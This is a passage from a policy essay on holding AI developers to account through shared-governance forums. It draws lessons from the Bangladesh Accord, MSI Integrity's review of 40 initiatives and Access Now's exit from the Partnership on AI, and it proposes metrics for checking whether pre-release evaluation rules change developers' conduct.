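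Much of the public information still comes from the companies. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, covered OpenAI's own account of how its work matches the code, published shortly before enforcement began. Such an account shows what a company claims to do, but outsiders need the underlying records to confirm it.

Those records are of little use to a regulator without the staff to examine them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments struggle to provide, and that the split between the AI Office and national authorities could delay action. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that by October 2026 the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. When the code came out, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work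 on the Act, told Andrews that Europe's credibility would depend on robust oversight, real consequences and continued dialogue with civil society. The first requests are a start on oversight, but they are too recent to show whether any company has changed its practices.

### Enforceable promises in the Bangladesh Accord

The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh put critics in charge of enforcement alongside the companies. On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several clothing factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Auditors working under a voluntary industry scheme had visited factories in the building to check working conditions, but the structure was outside their remit.

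Clothing brands and unions signed the Accord the following month. Over 200 brands eventually joined, along with two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. Four campaign groups signed as witnesses. The agreement bound the brands for five years and worked as follows:

- A steering committee ran the programme, with up to three seats for brands, the same number for unions, and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization.
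- Independent engineers inspected the factories. The Accord published their reports, with a repair plan, normally within six weeks.
- Brands had to make sure that factories could afford the repairs, and had to stop ordering from any factory that refused to make them.
- Either side could take a dispute to the steering committee and then to binding arbitration, and could ask a court in the company's home country to enforce the award.

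The Accord covered about 1,600 factories with roughly two million workers. When it handed its work in Bangladesh to a new local body in June 2020, it reported that factories had fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in the first inspections. Many repairs took years longer than planned, which is partly why the unions and an initial group of brands signed a second agreement in June 2017. It took effect in 2018, when the original expired.

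In 2016 the unions used the arbitration clause to bring cases against two brands for failing to make their suppliers fix hazards quickly enough. Both brands settled, one for $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. The settlements kept the brands' names confidential, although the system was otherwise unusually open.

These results depended on public pressure as well as the agreement's design. Unions and campaigners had drafted a similar agreement before the disaster, but it needed four brands to take effect, and by the end of 2012 only PVH and Tchibo had signed. Dozens more joined within weeks of the collapse, when newspapers were printing photographs of brand labels found in the rubble. An AI forum that copies the arbitration clause can't count on similar pressure to make companies accept it.

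The Accord's results should be compared with those of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which Walmart, Gap and other North American companies founded after refusing to join the Accord. The Alliance did not give unions an equal share of control. When it closed in 2018, it reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs. Both bodies reported their own figures for different factories, so this does not show that union seats and arbitration made no difference. The Alliance might also have done less without a stricter rival. Still, the pressure on buyers after Rana Plaza probably explains much of the progress under both schemes.

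AI differs in other ways. Engineers know how to recognise a locked fire exit or an overloaded column, but evaluators are still working out how to find dangerous behaviour in a model. The brands were also powerful customers of the factories they had to police. No customer has that much power over a leading AI developer, except perhaps a government or a very large cloud company. And the unions had a stronger claim to speak for the workers inside the buildings than most groups have to speak for everyone a model might harm.

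The Accord fell short on fair hearing because factory owners had to carry out the repairs and pay for many of them, but had no seats on the steering committee. The body that took over in 2020 gave them a third of the seats on its board. Mark Anner, who studies labour in supply chains, found in *Binding Power* (2018) that the price American buyers paid for Bangladeshi trousers had fallen by about 13% since the disaster. The owners could fairly say that brands were demanding safer buildings while paying less for the clothes. Small companies that build on a large developer's model could be in a similar position if the developer passes its obligations down to them.

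### What MSI Integrity found in 40 initiatives

Few forums in which companies and critics share control have powers comparable to the Accord's. MSI Integrity, a research group that grew out of a Harvard Law School clinic, studied 40 of these forums in *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020). All were international initiatives, including the Forest Stewardship Council, that set human rights standards for companies or governments in areas such as mining, farming, clothing and online privacy. The report examined who governed each initiative, how demanding its standards were, how it monitored members, and whether people who suffered harm could get a remedy.

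The study concluded that such initiatives can build trust and help participants learn from each other, but are not effective at holding companies to account or protecting people from abuse. Only about one in eight had representatives of the affected people on its governing body. Monitoring often relied on methods that were unlikely to detect abuses, and complaint systems rarely gave victims an adequate remedy. The study found little evidence that the initiatives had improved the lives of the people they were meant to protect.

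That last finding is easy to overstate, because the researchers mainly assessed how the initiatives were designed and run, and did not measure conditions at thousands of farms and factories before and after a company joined. A lack of evidence may mean that an initiative does nothing, or that nobody has measured its effects. Defenders of such initiatives can also object that only governments could meet the study's standard, and that where the government is weak or hostile, the alternative may be no check at all. This is a reasonable argument for keeping an initiative, but a poor one for claiming that it has solved the problem. Such claims were one of MSI Integrity's main concerns, since a reassuring label can reduce the pressure for a law.

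### Access Now's departure from the Partnership on AI

The digital rights group Access Now reached a similar conclusion as a member of the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 to study and promote good practice. Non-profit organisations soon held half the seats on the partnership's board. Access Now resigned in October 2020. In its resignation letter, it said that it valued the dialogue but had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or lead them to consult civil society systematically. It also saw a shrinking role for groups like itself.

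Access Now and the partnership also disagreed on principle. Access Now wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, while the partnership had published a guide earlier that year to how such systems work, without taking a position on whether anyone should use them. Because the partnership includes companies that sell the technology, it was unlikely to endorse a ban, and its failure to do so is weak evidence about whether it consulted fairly. The complaint about the companies' conduct is more serious, because Access Now joined to change that conduct.

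In 2023 the Partnership on AI published a framework on AI-generated media and asked the organisations that endorsed it, including OpenAI and TikTok, to submit case studies on how they had applied it. The published case studies give critics specific claims to challenge. But the companies choose and describe their own examples, so the studies can't show how often a company ignored the framework.

### Measuring whether conduct changed

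The secretariat should collect figures on developers' conduct before the talks begin. Counting the objections that altered the text doesn't show whether conduct changed, because a company may ignore the new wording or may already have been doing what it requires. For the 22-day clause, the secretariat could ask each developer how many working days outside evaluators had with each of its last three models before release. Without this baseline, a developer that had always allowed 22 days could present its existing practice as a concession.

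The forum also needs to know what would have happened without the standard. One method is to compare developers that adopted it with developers that did not. Suppose these are the average days of outside access:

| | Before the standard | A year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers that adopted it | 8 | 22 | +14 |
| Developers that did not | 7 | 13 | +6 |

Access also grew by six days among companies that did not adopt the standard, perhaps because customers had started to ask for it. The standard's estimated effect is therefore closer to eight days than to 14. Eight would be too high if the adopters had been planning longer tests anyway, and too low if the other companies were copying the standard without signing it.

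Ecologists have done something similar in forestry. For *FSC-certified forest management benefits large mammals compared to non-FSC* (2024), Joeri Zwerts and colleagues put camera traps in seven certified and seven uncertified logging areas in Gabon and the Republic of Congo, and recorded large mammals more often in the certified areas. Careful companies may have been more likely to seek certification, which could explain some of the difference, but the camera evidence didn't depend on the companies' descriptions of their own work.

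Days of access are still only a means to an end. Several other figures would help to show whether the wait makes models safer:

- **Changed releases.** How often did a developer delay, alter or cancel a release because of what the evaluators found? If the answer is never after 30 evaluations, the models may be very safe, but it is more likely that the tests are too easy or that developers are ignoring the results.
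- **Use of exceptions.** What share of releases went out as security repairs? A jump from 5% to 40% would suggest that developers had started to relabel ordinary updates.
- **Late discoveries.** How many serious faults came to light after release, and would a longer wait have caught them?
- **Costs.** How much did the wait cost small and large developers, and did any of them stop offering a model because of it?

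Someone other than the developers should collect these figures. Auditors hired by the companies, as under the White House accord, could do part of the work if the forum chose the questions and received the answers directly. Developers should be able to correct errors before publication, but not withhold results.

The people who raised the objections can check the rest. A year after adoption, the secretariat could send each of them the log entry with their objection and ask what has happened since. The developer from entry 31 could report whether it had been able to release urgent repairs at once. The safety group from entry 32 could look at the faults discovered after release and decide whether to ask for 40 days again.
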